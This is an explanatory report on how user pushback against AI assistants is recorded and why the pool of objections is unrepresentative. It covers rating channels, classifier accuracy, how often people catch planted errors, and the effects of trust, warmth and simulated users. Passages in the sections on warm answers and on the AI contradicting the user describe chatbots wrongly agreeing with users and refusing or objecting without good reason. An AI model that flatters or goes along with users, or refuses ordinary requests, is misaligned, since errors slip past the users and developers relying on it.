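# Selection effects in which users push back on AI answers

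## What counts as pushback and how it comes to be recorded

Users sometimes push back on AI assistants by telling them that a date is wrong or that their code does not run, or by refusing to let them carry out the next step. Companies that run assistants for many users accumulate these objections in large numbers, and developers would like to learn from them where their systems go wrong. But most users do not object to anything. They may stay silent because the answer was right, or because they missed the mistake, saw it and let it pass, or gave up and closed the window. Recorded objections are therefore subject to a *selection effect*, which means that the cases that enter the sample differ from those that stay out of it.

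*Pushback*, or an objection, is any message or action in which a user doubts, disputes, corrects or rejects what the AI said. The *pool* is all the objections recorded across a system's conversations, and a *silent conversation* is one without a recorded objection. The pool can mislead even if every objection in it is sincere and comes from a real, separate person, because the people and mistakes in it are not typical of those outside it.

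*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates the users of coding agents (programs that edit and run code on a person's behalf), has a usable definition of pushback. It counts a reaction as pushback if the person corrects the agent, rejects what it did or proposed, interrupts it, or changes course because of what it did. Giving the next instruction, answering the agent's question, or asking for an explanation does not count, but a question that doubts a choice the agent made does. Tone alone does not decide whether a reaction counts, which is sensible because people can accept work curtly or reject it politely.

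Polite objections are easy to find. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied how people respond to the chatbot's plain errors in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. One user who was given the wrong catalogue number for the asteroid Perdix phrased the correction as a question, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Other users contradicted the chatbot flatly, asked whether it had hallucinated, or complained about its behavior. Some tested it with questions they already knew the answer to, which look like any other request until the user comments on the result.

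### The channels

Users can object to an answer by typing a message or by clicking a thumbs-down or report button, but far fewer use the buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over some 36,000 turns, the developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times, or on 0.6% of turns. A language model classified the tone of their messages as negative in about 7% of turns. Negative messages therefore outnumbered ratings of both kinds by more than ten to one, even in a sample that excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests.

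Ratings are also mostly positive, while feedback in typed messages is mostly negative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the ratings that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude submitted in October and November 2024 were thumbs-up. It cautions that people who click are a self-selected group and that rates among them do not carry over to general traffic. In the Google logs, negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found a ratio of about fifteen to one in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations that members of the public held with 25 models. Their explanation is that a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks get the user nothing. The comparison between ratings and typed messages is rough because the products and users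 differ, but neither channel is a reliable measure of how satisfied users are.

Users of AI agents can object by refusing permission for a step or by stopping the agent midway. Which they do depends partly on whether the agent is set to ask for approval at each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic thinks newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Counting only interruptions would make newcomers look more content than they are.

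Leaving without a word is not recorded as an objection, and its meaning is ambiguous. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, and explains this by saying that people who have what they want tend to stop typing. But people who have given up on getting it also stop typing. Conversations with only one question and one answer can't contain a typed objection to the answer. These made up a third of the conversations in the Google logs and about two thirds of those in LMSYS, where 334,319 of the million conversations remained after Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed them.

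Even users who continue the conversation may show little sign of dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and tested how well GPT-5.1 and other methods could tell from a user's next message whether it followed such an answer. On a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection 100%, GPT-5.1 scored about 26% and the best of the other methods about 33%. The dataset is small (107 dialogues), but both scores are far below 100%, which suggests that much dissatisfaction leaves no sign in the text that a reader could find.

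### Finding objections in chat logs

Clicks and interruptions arrive in the log already labelled. Typed objections do not, and someone has to dig them out.

The simplest way to find pushback is a word search. Erdal looked for user messages that opened with words such as "no" or "actually", or had "wrong" or "incorrect" in the first sentence. Erdal wanted only English conversations without code in which the user pressed the point at least twice, and the search found four. It missed a fifth, which was found by browsing. Erdal then noticed that the chatbot usually apologised when challenged, searched for consecutive apologies instead, and found 19 more. This second method depends on how readily the model apologises, so it would find less pushback against a model that apologised less, even if users challenged it just as often.

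Most researchers now use a language model to identify pushback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote a prompt that describes four kinds of negative feedback: the user repeats or rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong and corrects it, says it is wrong without correcting it, or asks for something that was missing. A fifth category covers praise. The model copies and labels each passage that fits a category, and a script discards any passage that does not appear in the user's messages.

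The classifier is judged by its *recall*, the share of real cases of pushback that it finds, and its *precision*, the share of the cases it flags that are real. The researchers decide which cases are real by reading a sample themselves.

| Study | Conversations | Classifier | Target | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024 | LMSYS | Mixtral-8x7B | any feedback | 58% | 43% |
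| Liu and colleagues | LMSYS, WildChat | GPT-4o-mini | any feedback | 36% | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues | LMSYS, WildChat | GPT-4o-mini | negative feedback | 58% | 30% |
| Shi and colleagues | WildChat | GPT-4o | dissatisfaction | 48% | 83% |

The second and third rows come from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), and the last row comes from *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The classifiers in the table missed between two fifths and two thirds of what human readers found. They also produced many false positives. In one example from LMSYS, a chatbot explained how it works, the user asked whether it could run on a home computer, and the classifier labeled the question a complaint about a missing detail.

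All of these models are old, and a current one would presumably do better. It would not reach 100%, because some messages are unclear and even human readers disagreed about them. The people who marked dissatisfaction for Shi and colleagues had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How often users object depends on how one counts

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS. Many LMSYS users come to test models, while people bring more everyday tasks to WildChat. By the researchers' count, 106 of 148 follow-up messages in the LMSYS conversations contained feedback, as did 165 of 179 in WildChat. In LMSYS, the share rose from 43 of 74 second messages to 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward.

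Those figures need two qualifications. The LMSYS conversations came from a set that earlier annotators had picked because it contained feedback. "Feedback" here also includes thanks, rephrasings and requests for more detail, much of which is not pushback in the sense of disputing an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 LMSYS conversations by hand and found 92 negative cases, but users told the model it was wrong in only 31 of them.

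Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply a stricter list of complaints to the same WildChat collection and found dissatisfaction in 27,711 of 628,467 utterances, or 4.4%. Liu and colleagues counted 92%, about twenty times as much. Counting missed cases might double the lower figure, but the rest of the difference has to come from what each team counted and which conversations it read.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. The 27,711 utterances that Shi and colleagues counted were 4.4% of all utterances, but they appeared in 9.1% of conversations (13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn conversations). Long conversations offer more chances to object. If each follow-up message had an independent 5% chance of containing an objection, 5% of conversations with one follow-up would contain an objection, compared with 40% of those with ten, even though users were equally critical in both. Leaving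 out one-question conversations also raises the figure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted feedback from 115,312 LMSYS conversations, which is 34% of those with a follow-up but under 12% of the full million.

Rates per user differ from rates per message or per conversation. Suppose nine people each hold one conversation with two follow-up messages and never object, while a tenth holds ten conversations with five follow-ups each and objects once in every conversation. Then 15% of follow-up messages contain an objection, 53% of conversations do, and 10% of users have ever objected. All three figures are correct, but converting one into another requires knowing how the objections are spread across conversations and people, which published studies seldom report. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports typed pushback on 45.7% of coding-agent turns, which therefore cannot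 be compared with the 2% of Google conversations that contained a thumb rating.

### What the extracted objections are worth

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on conversations that drew negative feedback helps a model more than training on random ones, as it should if objections mark the model's weak points. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for both kinds of conversation and trained two small models on each set. On WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, the random conversations did as well or better in every comparison. On a set of short, hand-written questions, the results were mixed. One possible reason is that some of the objections followed vague requests. In LMSYS, the prompts behind negative feedback scored lower on a quality rubric than random prompts did (0.231 against 0.311), though WildChat showed no such gap.

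They also tested whether the wording of an objection helps a model repair its answer, and an automatic scorer mostly preferred new answers written without the objection. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute that result in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that objections do help and that automatic judges miss the improvement. They asked a larger and a smaller model to improve a faulty answer, with and without the user's objection. On 1,000 real cases, the objection raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They then took the cases in which only the answer written with the objection had fixed the problem and asked a strong language model which answer was better. It chose the fixed one in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

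The evidence is better for planted errors than for real ones. When the researchers inserted a mistake themselves, and so knew the right answer, the objection raised the larger model's repair rate from 86% to 96%. Human checkers largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on what had been repaired in these cases (a kappa of 0.81), but agreement fell to 0.24 on real conversations. The real cases were also limited to feedback judged to apply to anyone who asked the same question, which was only 47.9% of the feedback extracted. The rest was personal, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan.

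The two papers disagree less than it seems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that an objection often contains information the model lacked. The comparison with random conversations tested whether conversations with objections are a good guide to where the model fails, which is a different question (though automatic judges scored that comparison too). An objection can be informative about one answer even if the conversations with objections are a poor guide to the model's other answers.

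### From a wrong answer to a logged objection

For an error to show up in the pool, four things have to happen in order. The answer is wrong, the user notices, the user objects, and the objection reaches the log. The share of all answers that are wrong is the *error rate*, *e*. The probability that a wrong answer draws a recorded objection is the *hit rate*, *a*, and it is the product of the last three steps, each taken among the cases that survived the one before:

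*a* = P(user notices, given an error) × P(user objects, given that they noticed) × P(log records it, given that they objected)

As a made-up example, suppose users notice 30% of errors, object to 40% of those they notice, and every objection reaches the log. Then *a* = 0.30 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.12, and the other 88% of errors go unrecorded. A final factor of 1 is reasonable when users object by pressing a button. When they type their objections and a classifier must find them, a recall of 58% lowers *a* to 0.07. A better classifier can recover that loss, but it can't raise *a* above 0.12, because users never objected to the other errors.

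Direct measurements of *a* are scarce because someone must find the errors independently of the users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) report that in 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators marked 48 errors and only 11 instances of user feedback. Even if each instance concerned a different error, the hit rate was at most 0.23. The chatbot was primitive, so its errors were presumably easier to spot than those of a fluent modern system, but its users may also have expected less of it.

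The product omits cases in which a user objects to a wrong answer for an unrelated reason, such as its length, and never notices the error. Such cases are probably common. When annotators sorted the complaints in WildChat for Shi and colleagues, half were requests for revision and only 18.55% pointed to a factual mistake.

Users also object to correct answers. They sometimes misremember things, and Nam and colleagues point out that a person can be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand and pleased with a subtly wrong one. The *false objection rate*, *b*, is the probability that a correct answer draws a recorded objection. Classifiers raise this rate when they mistake other messages for complaints.

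### Gaps that sorting can repair, and gaps that it cannot

Neither *a* nor *b* is the same for every user and topic, and how much harm this does depends on why they vary. For example, a man who tracks his weight might skip the scale mostly at weekends because he sleeps in. His records then contain too few weekends, but he can correct this by counting each recorded weekend slightly more, since he knows which days were weekends and the ones he recorded resemble the ones he missed. In *ignorable selection* like this, the recorded cases resemble the missing ones within groups that the records identify. If he instead skips the scale when he suspects he has gained weight, the missing days are the heavy ones. Adjusting for the day of the week doesn't correct this *non-ignorable selection*, because whether a weight is recorded depends on the weight itself.

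If people on phones object less than people at a desk, and the log records the device, analysts can adjust for the difference. If users are less likely to object to a convincing error than to an obvious one, analysts can't make the same adjustment, because the log doesn't identify the errors that drew no objection. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues captured, for example, the average success rating was 73.2 out of 100. If those sessions were only four-fifths of the total, and users had abandoned the rest with nothing logged, and the abandoned sessions deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6, but the captured sessions would look the same.

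Whether such gaps matter also depends on what a developer wants from the pool. To estimate from objections how often the system errs, the developer needs the actual values of *a* and *b*. A developer deciding what to fix first may care only about where the system errs most, for example in tax or medical questions. In that case a very low hit rate does no harm, provided it is equally low in both subjects and false objections are equally common in both. The developer may also want to know which way the system errs, such as whether a medical assistant too often tells people not to worry or too often sends them to hospital. Someone sent to hospital unnecessarily will usually learn of the mistake the same day, but someone wrongly told not to worry may not learn of it for months, and by then is unlikely to go back to the conversation and press a button.

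## Who notices that an answer is wrong

Users can't dispute an error they haven't noticed. Chat logs don't show how often users miss errors, so researchers plant errors and record who catches them.

### How many planted errors people catch

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with a chatbot's help, such as choosing an apartment or getting a smart lock installed. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement of the task. For example, when a task required installation within a week, the chatbot proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on screen beside the answer, and the instructions told people to compare the two. Afterwards the researchers explained each error and asked whether the person had noticed it. People said they had noticed 50% of the errors in one version of the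 experiment and 40% in the other. Both figures may be too high, because people can easily believe they noticed an error once someone has pointed it out.

People could also write to the chatbot to ask for changes. They named the error in 72% of the cases where they said they had noticed it, and in at most 4% of the others. On a further 23% of the faulty answers, people suspected a problem but had not identified it. They accepted the faulty paragraph in 90% of these cases, about as often as people who had noticed nothing (92%).

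In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to give false information and defend it, then logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with it. In a task that asked people to rank survival gear, some hesitated, questioned the chatbot, and then adopted its ranking anyway. That pattern comes from only nine people, but it means that a doubtful question in a chat log does not always come from someone who has caught an error. In other tasks, people who kept fewer of the errors tended to read the task material first and to edit what they pasted. Such edits correct the user's own document but don't appear in the chat.

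*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They could consult a chatbot that randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. In 19.7% of these cases they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle, and in the rest they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

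Many people would have made those mistakes without the chatbot. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, compared with 31.5% for people who had a faulty one. This makes no difference to which objections get made, because someone who would have given the same wrong answer has no reason to object to it.

People may even question wrong answers less than right ones. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people asked a follow-up question after 29.2% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 34.4% of its right ones. They also spent less time on the questions it got wrong and felt more confident about them, although they answered only 24.6% of those correctly. The paper suggests that the wrong answers may have matched people's intuitions. Follow-up questions would have been a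 poor way for a developer to find the chatbot's errors.

People caught between roughly a fifth and a half of the planted errors, depending on the task. Real users might do better, because they know their own affairs and have something to lose, or worse, because nobody has told them to check.

### Trust, doubt and checking

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gives the most detailed account of who accepts wrong answers. Its 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could question the chatbot, search the web or consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

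The researchers counted participants as agreeing with the chatbot if they chose the same option. They estimated how agreement varied with what people reported about themselves and the questions, separately for the chatbot's right and wrong answers. The table converts their coefficients into multipliers of the odds of agreeing, where 1 means no effect. Each row except the last compares people one standard deviation apart.

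| | Odds of agreeing when the chatbot was right | Odds of agreeing when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| Rating the question as harder for the chatbot | × 0.21 | × 0.15 |
| More familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| More confidence in one's own answer | × 1.1 (not significant) | × 0.75 |
| More knowledge of AI terms | × 0.86 (not significant) | × 0.86 (not significant) |
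| Warm instead of neutral chatbot | × 1.9 (not significant) | × 2.1 |

When the chatbot was wrong, the coefficient for trust was 0.71, so one standard deviation more trust doubles the odds of accepting its answer. Someone who would otherwise accept a wrong answer half the time would then accept it about two thirds of the time. Trusting people also agreed more with right answers, so trust helped them when the chatbot was right.

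The belief that a question was too hard for the chatbot had the largest effect, leading people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Confidence was the only factor that lowered agreement when the chatbot was wrong but made little difference when it was right.

The timing of the ratings makes these results harder to interpret. Participants rated a question's difficulty and their own confidence after answering it. Someone who looked up the answer and found the chatbot wrong would naturally report high confidence and call the question hard for a chatbot, so catching the error could have caused both ratings. The researchers measured trust at the end of the task, so participants who had caught several errors may have lowered their trust ratings as a result. That would exaggerate the effect of trust on catching errors.

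The browsing records don't have this problem, and they show that checking was mostly a habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open these websites. One participant explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

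Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either, probably in large part because the researchers chose each wrong answer from the most common misleading search results. People who checked could easily find a page with the same mistake as the chatbot's. For example, bottlenose dolphins passed the mirror test in 2001, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many pages say that elephants passed first. A search would more easily expose an error that the chatbot had made up.

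The sample may also be unusual. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may differ from other users in how much they trust software.

### Whether the people who catch errors know more

Yazan and colleagues found little evidence that people who object to a chatbot's answers are simply better informed than the rest, which weakens the case for developers treating objections as a kind of expert review. Distrustful people rejected more wrong answers and more right ones, so an objection from a habitual sceptic is weaker evidence of an error than the same objection from someone who usually accepts what the chatbot says.

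Familiarity with a topic even made people more likely to accept wrong answers about it. But nobody in the experiment was likely to be an expert. Average familiarity ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale, depending on the question, so the more familiar participants had probably just heard something about the topic. Someone who vaguely remembers a story about elephants and mirrors may be easier to mislead than someone who knows nothing, but this is weak evidence about how an expert, such as a zoologist, would respond.

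The researchers measured knowledge of AI by asking participants how well they understood seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". When the chatbot was wrong, people with higher scores were not significantly less likely to agree with it, but they were more likely to choose the correct answer, with odds about 1.5 times as high per standard deviation. Both can be true because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. If the same holds outside the experiment, users who know more about AI would send more accurate corrections, but not necessarily many more of them.

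Reasoning ability made a clearer difference in the puzzle experiments. Among people who had consulted a faulty chatbot, Shaw and Nave found that those with fluid intelligence one standard deviation higher (measured by a short timed test) had 0.37 times the odds of following the error instead of correcting it. For enjoyment of effortful thinking, the figure was 0.46. Trust in AI multiplied the odds by 4.4. Intelligence may matter more here than in fact questions because a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while a question such as which animal passed a test first requires outside knowledge.

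*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) asked people to judge whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors. Their judgments were generally less accurate when errors were present. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, judged less accurately (odds ratio 0.72), although this trait sounds helpful. Perhaps they were too willing to consider the AI's version, though this is a guess.

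Professional knowledge does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors. These averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was presumably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss might have been larger if everyone had looked at the suggestions.

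Whether people reject a wrong answer can depend as much on the situation as on the person. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents per correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These people rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither money nor feedback. In another experiment, a 30-second limit had the opposite effect, and people reached a correct solution in only 6.2% of encounters with a faulty answer.

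Ordinary users get feedback in some subjects and not in others. A programmer may find out within seconds that the code fails, while someone who asks about the history of a law may never learn that the answer was wrong. Users who get feedback are regularly reminded that the system makes mistakes, and the experiment suggests that such reminders, together with a reason to care, make people better at catching the next one. Because of both the feedback and the reminders, the pool probably contains more of the errors in the answers these users receive.

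### Warm and attentive answers

The style of an answer can also make an error harder to catch. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a warm chatbot that supplied the same facts as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The odds of people agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided whether to trust it.

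The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The researchers emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but the effect for right answers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). When they combined all the answers, the effect was smaller and not significant. The data fit a general tendency to go along with a friendly chatbot better than a particular susceptibility to its errors, and even that general tendency is uncertain.

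In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a related feature by varying how conversational an AI assistant was when it gave 477 people health misinformation. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the more conversational version more credible. According to the researchers, it made people less inclined to think of the assistant as a machine without human judgment.

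Some participants also saw a warning icon or a button that checked the answer against evidence. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Only people who clicked the button found the information less credible, and nearly half of those who could choose clicked it. People who already had doubts may have been more likely to click, which could explain part of the drop. The experiment also measured how credible people found the information, which is not quite the same as whether they caught the error.

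Asking users about their preferences can be useful, but it can also discourage scrutiny. In one version of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues had the chatbot ask two such questions before it answered. People who answered them spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds on average, compared with 81) and accepted more of the faulty recommendations without changes (52%, compared with 39%). They also accepted more of the correct ones.

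People who had answered the chatbot's questions were also more likely to accept an answer if the error was in a part the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60% of these answers, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. In an error of the first kind, a user might say that they would like to fit the lock themselves, and the chatbot would follow that preference but miss the deadline for installation. People seem to have taken the fact that it followed their answer on one point as a sign that the rest of that part was right.

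### Code and documents

Users of real systems question finished-looking work less than other answers. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) used a language model to check 9,830 conversations with Claude for 11 behaviors that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. The conversations are from one week in January 2026, and each has several exchanges. Claude produced code, a document or another finished item in 1,209 of them.

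Users gave Claude more direction in those conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Shorter exchanges probably don't explain these lower rates, since users were also 9.7 points more likely to keep refining the work. Across the whole sample, conversations with such refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning, so we would expect more challenges here.

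Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. It also offers two other explanations, which the data can't rule out. Factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, or users may check the work where Anthropic can't see it, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Anthropic cautions that its users were probably early adopters and that the findings are correlations.

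Which errors go unreported depends on which of these explanations is right. Users who run their code will notice when it crashes and may come back to complain, but they may not notice when it runs without crashing and prints the wrong total. Users who accept code because it looks right will miss both kinds of error until something goes wrong later. The chat log would show much the same drop in questioning in either case.

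### Which errors and users go missing

Some kinds of error are much harder to notice than others. Before their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted a source linked in the answer. Six people caught the broken requirement and only one caught the factual error. If both kinds of error were equally common and users objected to every error they noticed, there would be six complaints about broken requirements for every one about a false fact. A developer might conclude that the system was bad at following instructions but fairly reliable on facts.

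A sample of 21 can't establish that ratio, but the direction makes sense. People could find the broken requirement by comparing two texts on the same screen, but they had to open a source to find the factual error. In the main experiment, people opened sources for fewer than half of the answers. The researchers left factual errors out of that experiment because so few people had caught them in the trial run, so its catch rates of 40% and 50% are for a kind of error chosen partly because people could catch it.

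Users are also likely to miss errors that match what they already believe or that other websites repeat. They do not reliably doubt the answers they should. In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants did worst on a question about the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers found that this question was also the hardest for chatbots, yet participants rated it as one of the two easiest for the chatbot to answer.

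Users who trust the system, are in a hurry or never find out how its advice turned out are the most likely to be missing from the pool of people who push back. The pool therefore over-represents sceptical people with time to check. Logs rarely record any of these traits, and frequency of use is a poor substitute. In the same experiment, people who used chatbots more often trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33) but also knew more about them (0.41). Their trust would lead them to miss more errors, while their knowledge might help them correct the ones they catch.

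## Who objects once they disagree

A user who thinks the AI has made a mistake still has to decide whether to say so. Typing a correction takes time and effort, so it makes sense only for someone who cares about the answer, feels entitled to contradict the AI and expects to get a better answer by doing so.

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a company or other organisation lets them down. They can use *voice*, which means complaining in the hope of improvement, or *exit*, which means leaving. Pushback is a form of voice. A user who closes the window, asks a rival chatbot or looks the answer up elsewhere has chosen exit. Hirschman worried that the customers who care most about quality, and would make the most useful complaints, are often the first to leave. Chatbots are easy to leave, so developers may be losing some of their best critics.

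Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, draw on a related theory from organisational psychology that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the mental effort, time and social downsides. The theory is plausible, but chat logs are a poor test of it because they record what people wrote, not what they expected.

### When the AI contradicts the user

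Someone may object to an answer because it is wrong or because it contradicts them. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tried to separate these reasons using WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025.

Huang looked for answers in which the chatbot clearly challenged or explicitly endorsed a view that the user had stated as their own, leaving out cases where the two were already arguing. To find challenges, Huang ranked answers by their wording and kept the top 0.6% as candidates. A second ranking and a check by a GPT model supplied the candidate endorsements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then made the final decision on each candidate without seeing how the user responded. The resulting sample had 868 challenges and 953 endorsements, each from a different conversation. The main results cover the 1,777 cases that had both a reply from the user and a reply from a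 simulated user for comparison.

Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read each reply without the rest of the conversation and labelled it as pushback or not. Replies in which users simply insisted on their own position counted as pushback. On a public collection of disagreements from recommendation dialogues, the model found only about 45% of the disagreements, and about 86% of the replies it flagged were real disagreements. If it did equally badly on WildChat, the true rates of pushback would be nearly twice the measured ones. The comparison between challenges and endorsements is more reliable, as long as the model missed similar shares of both.

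Users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Huang separately counted replies in which users said the chatbot had misread them. Including these replies raises the figures to 26.2% and 11.1% but barely changes the ratio between them.

Huang then had a model judge whether the chatbot's position was correct. The table compares how often real users pushed back in each case with how often a simulated user, played by GPT-6 Luna, did.

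| The chatbot's position | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected more often when the chatbot correctly contradicted them (19.3%) than when it wrongly agreed with them (12.2%). The pool of objections will therefore contain few of the errors a chatbot makes by agreeing with users, and a fair number of complaints about correct answers.

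The effect of correctness itself is uncertain. Users pushed back only 4.5 percentage points more often after incorrect challenges than after correct ones, and the margins of error overlap (17.8% to 29.7% for incorrect challenges, 16.2% to 22.5% for correct ones). When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of 150 challenges instead, users had pushed back after 26.6% of those it considered incorrect and 13.8% of those it considered correct. That gap is almost three times as wide, but it is based on only 28 objections. By a rough calculation, the true gap in that comparison could be anywhere from about zero to 26 points, so the two results are compatible.

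The two models agreed only moderately about which challenges were correct (a kappa of 0.52). Labeling mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, because they mix correct and incorrect challenges together. "Incorrect" was also defined broadly, and often meant that the chatbot had refused or objected without good reason rather than stated a false fact. How much one objection counts as evidence of an error depends heavily on which of the two gaps is closer to the truth.

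The study has other limitations. It did not assign challenges and endorsements at random, and the two groups differ in topic, date and how far into the conversation they occurred. Perhaps chatbots contradict people mostly on contentious subjects, which attract argumentative users. The ranking also favored blunt challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back on only 8% to 10%, about the same as for endorsements in the main sample, although 50 cases are too few to establish a rate. The study also covers only views that users volunteered. People who ask a question without having a view on it can also get a wrong answer, and they have less reason to argue.

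The main results also leave out users who never replied. Huang checked this with a random sample of 300 of the answers, including those that got no reply, and counted leaving as not objecting. Users then pushed back after 14.0% of challenges and 6.7% of endorsements. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, so contradicting people seems to make them more likely both to object and to leave.

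Data from another product offer some support. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups analyse conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Early results from the University of Oxford group show that people pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. This is again only a correlation, but it concerns newer models and different users. The difference in users is useful because WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does.

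### Simulated users object for different reasons

Researchers often use language models to simulate users because recruiting people is slow and expensive. If simulated users objected as real ones do, a developer could plant errors in a chatbot's answers and count how many draw objections. Huang tested whether simulated users behave this way by giving several models the same conversations and asking each to write the user's next message.

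When GPT-6 Luna played the user, it pushed back equally often whether the chatbot challenged or endorsed the user's view (27.1% of the time in each case), but it was far more likely to object when the chatbot's answer was incorrect. It also disputed views it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it fails. Among 20 conversations of this kind, Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10, and no real user did.

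Part of the contrast comes from how Luna phrased its disagreement. After a challenge, 21.2% of its messages complained that the chatbot had misread the request, compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang had a model examine 40 of these complaints, and about half insisted on the original request in different words. If 30% to 50% of the complaints count as pushback, Luna is still less sensitive to contradiction than real users are. If all of them count, that difference disappears, but Luna still objects much more to incorrect answers than to correct ones.

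Huang also tried Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 conversations. They came closer to human behavior in that they pushed back more after challenges, but they objected far too often. Sonnet disputed half of the challenges, while the real users in those conversations disputed 21%. Both models also objected more when the chatbot was wrong.
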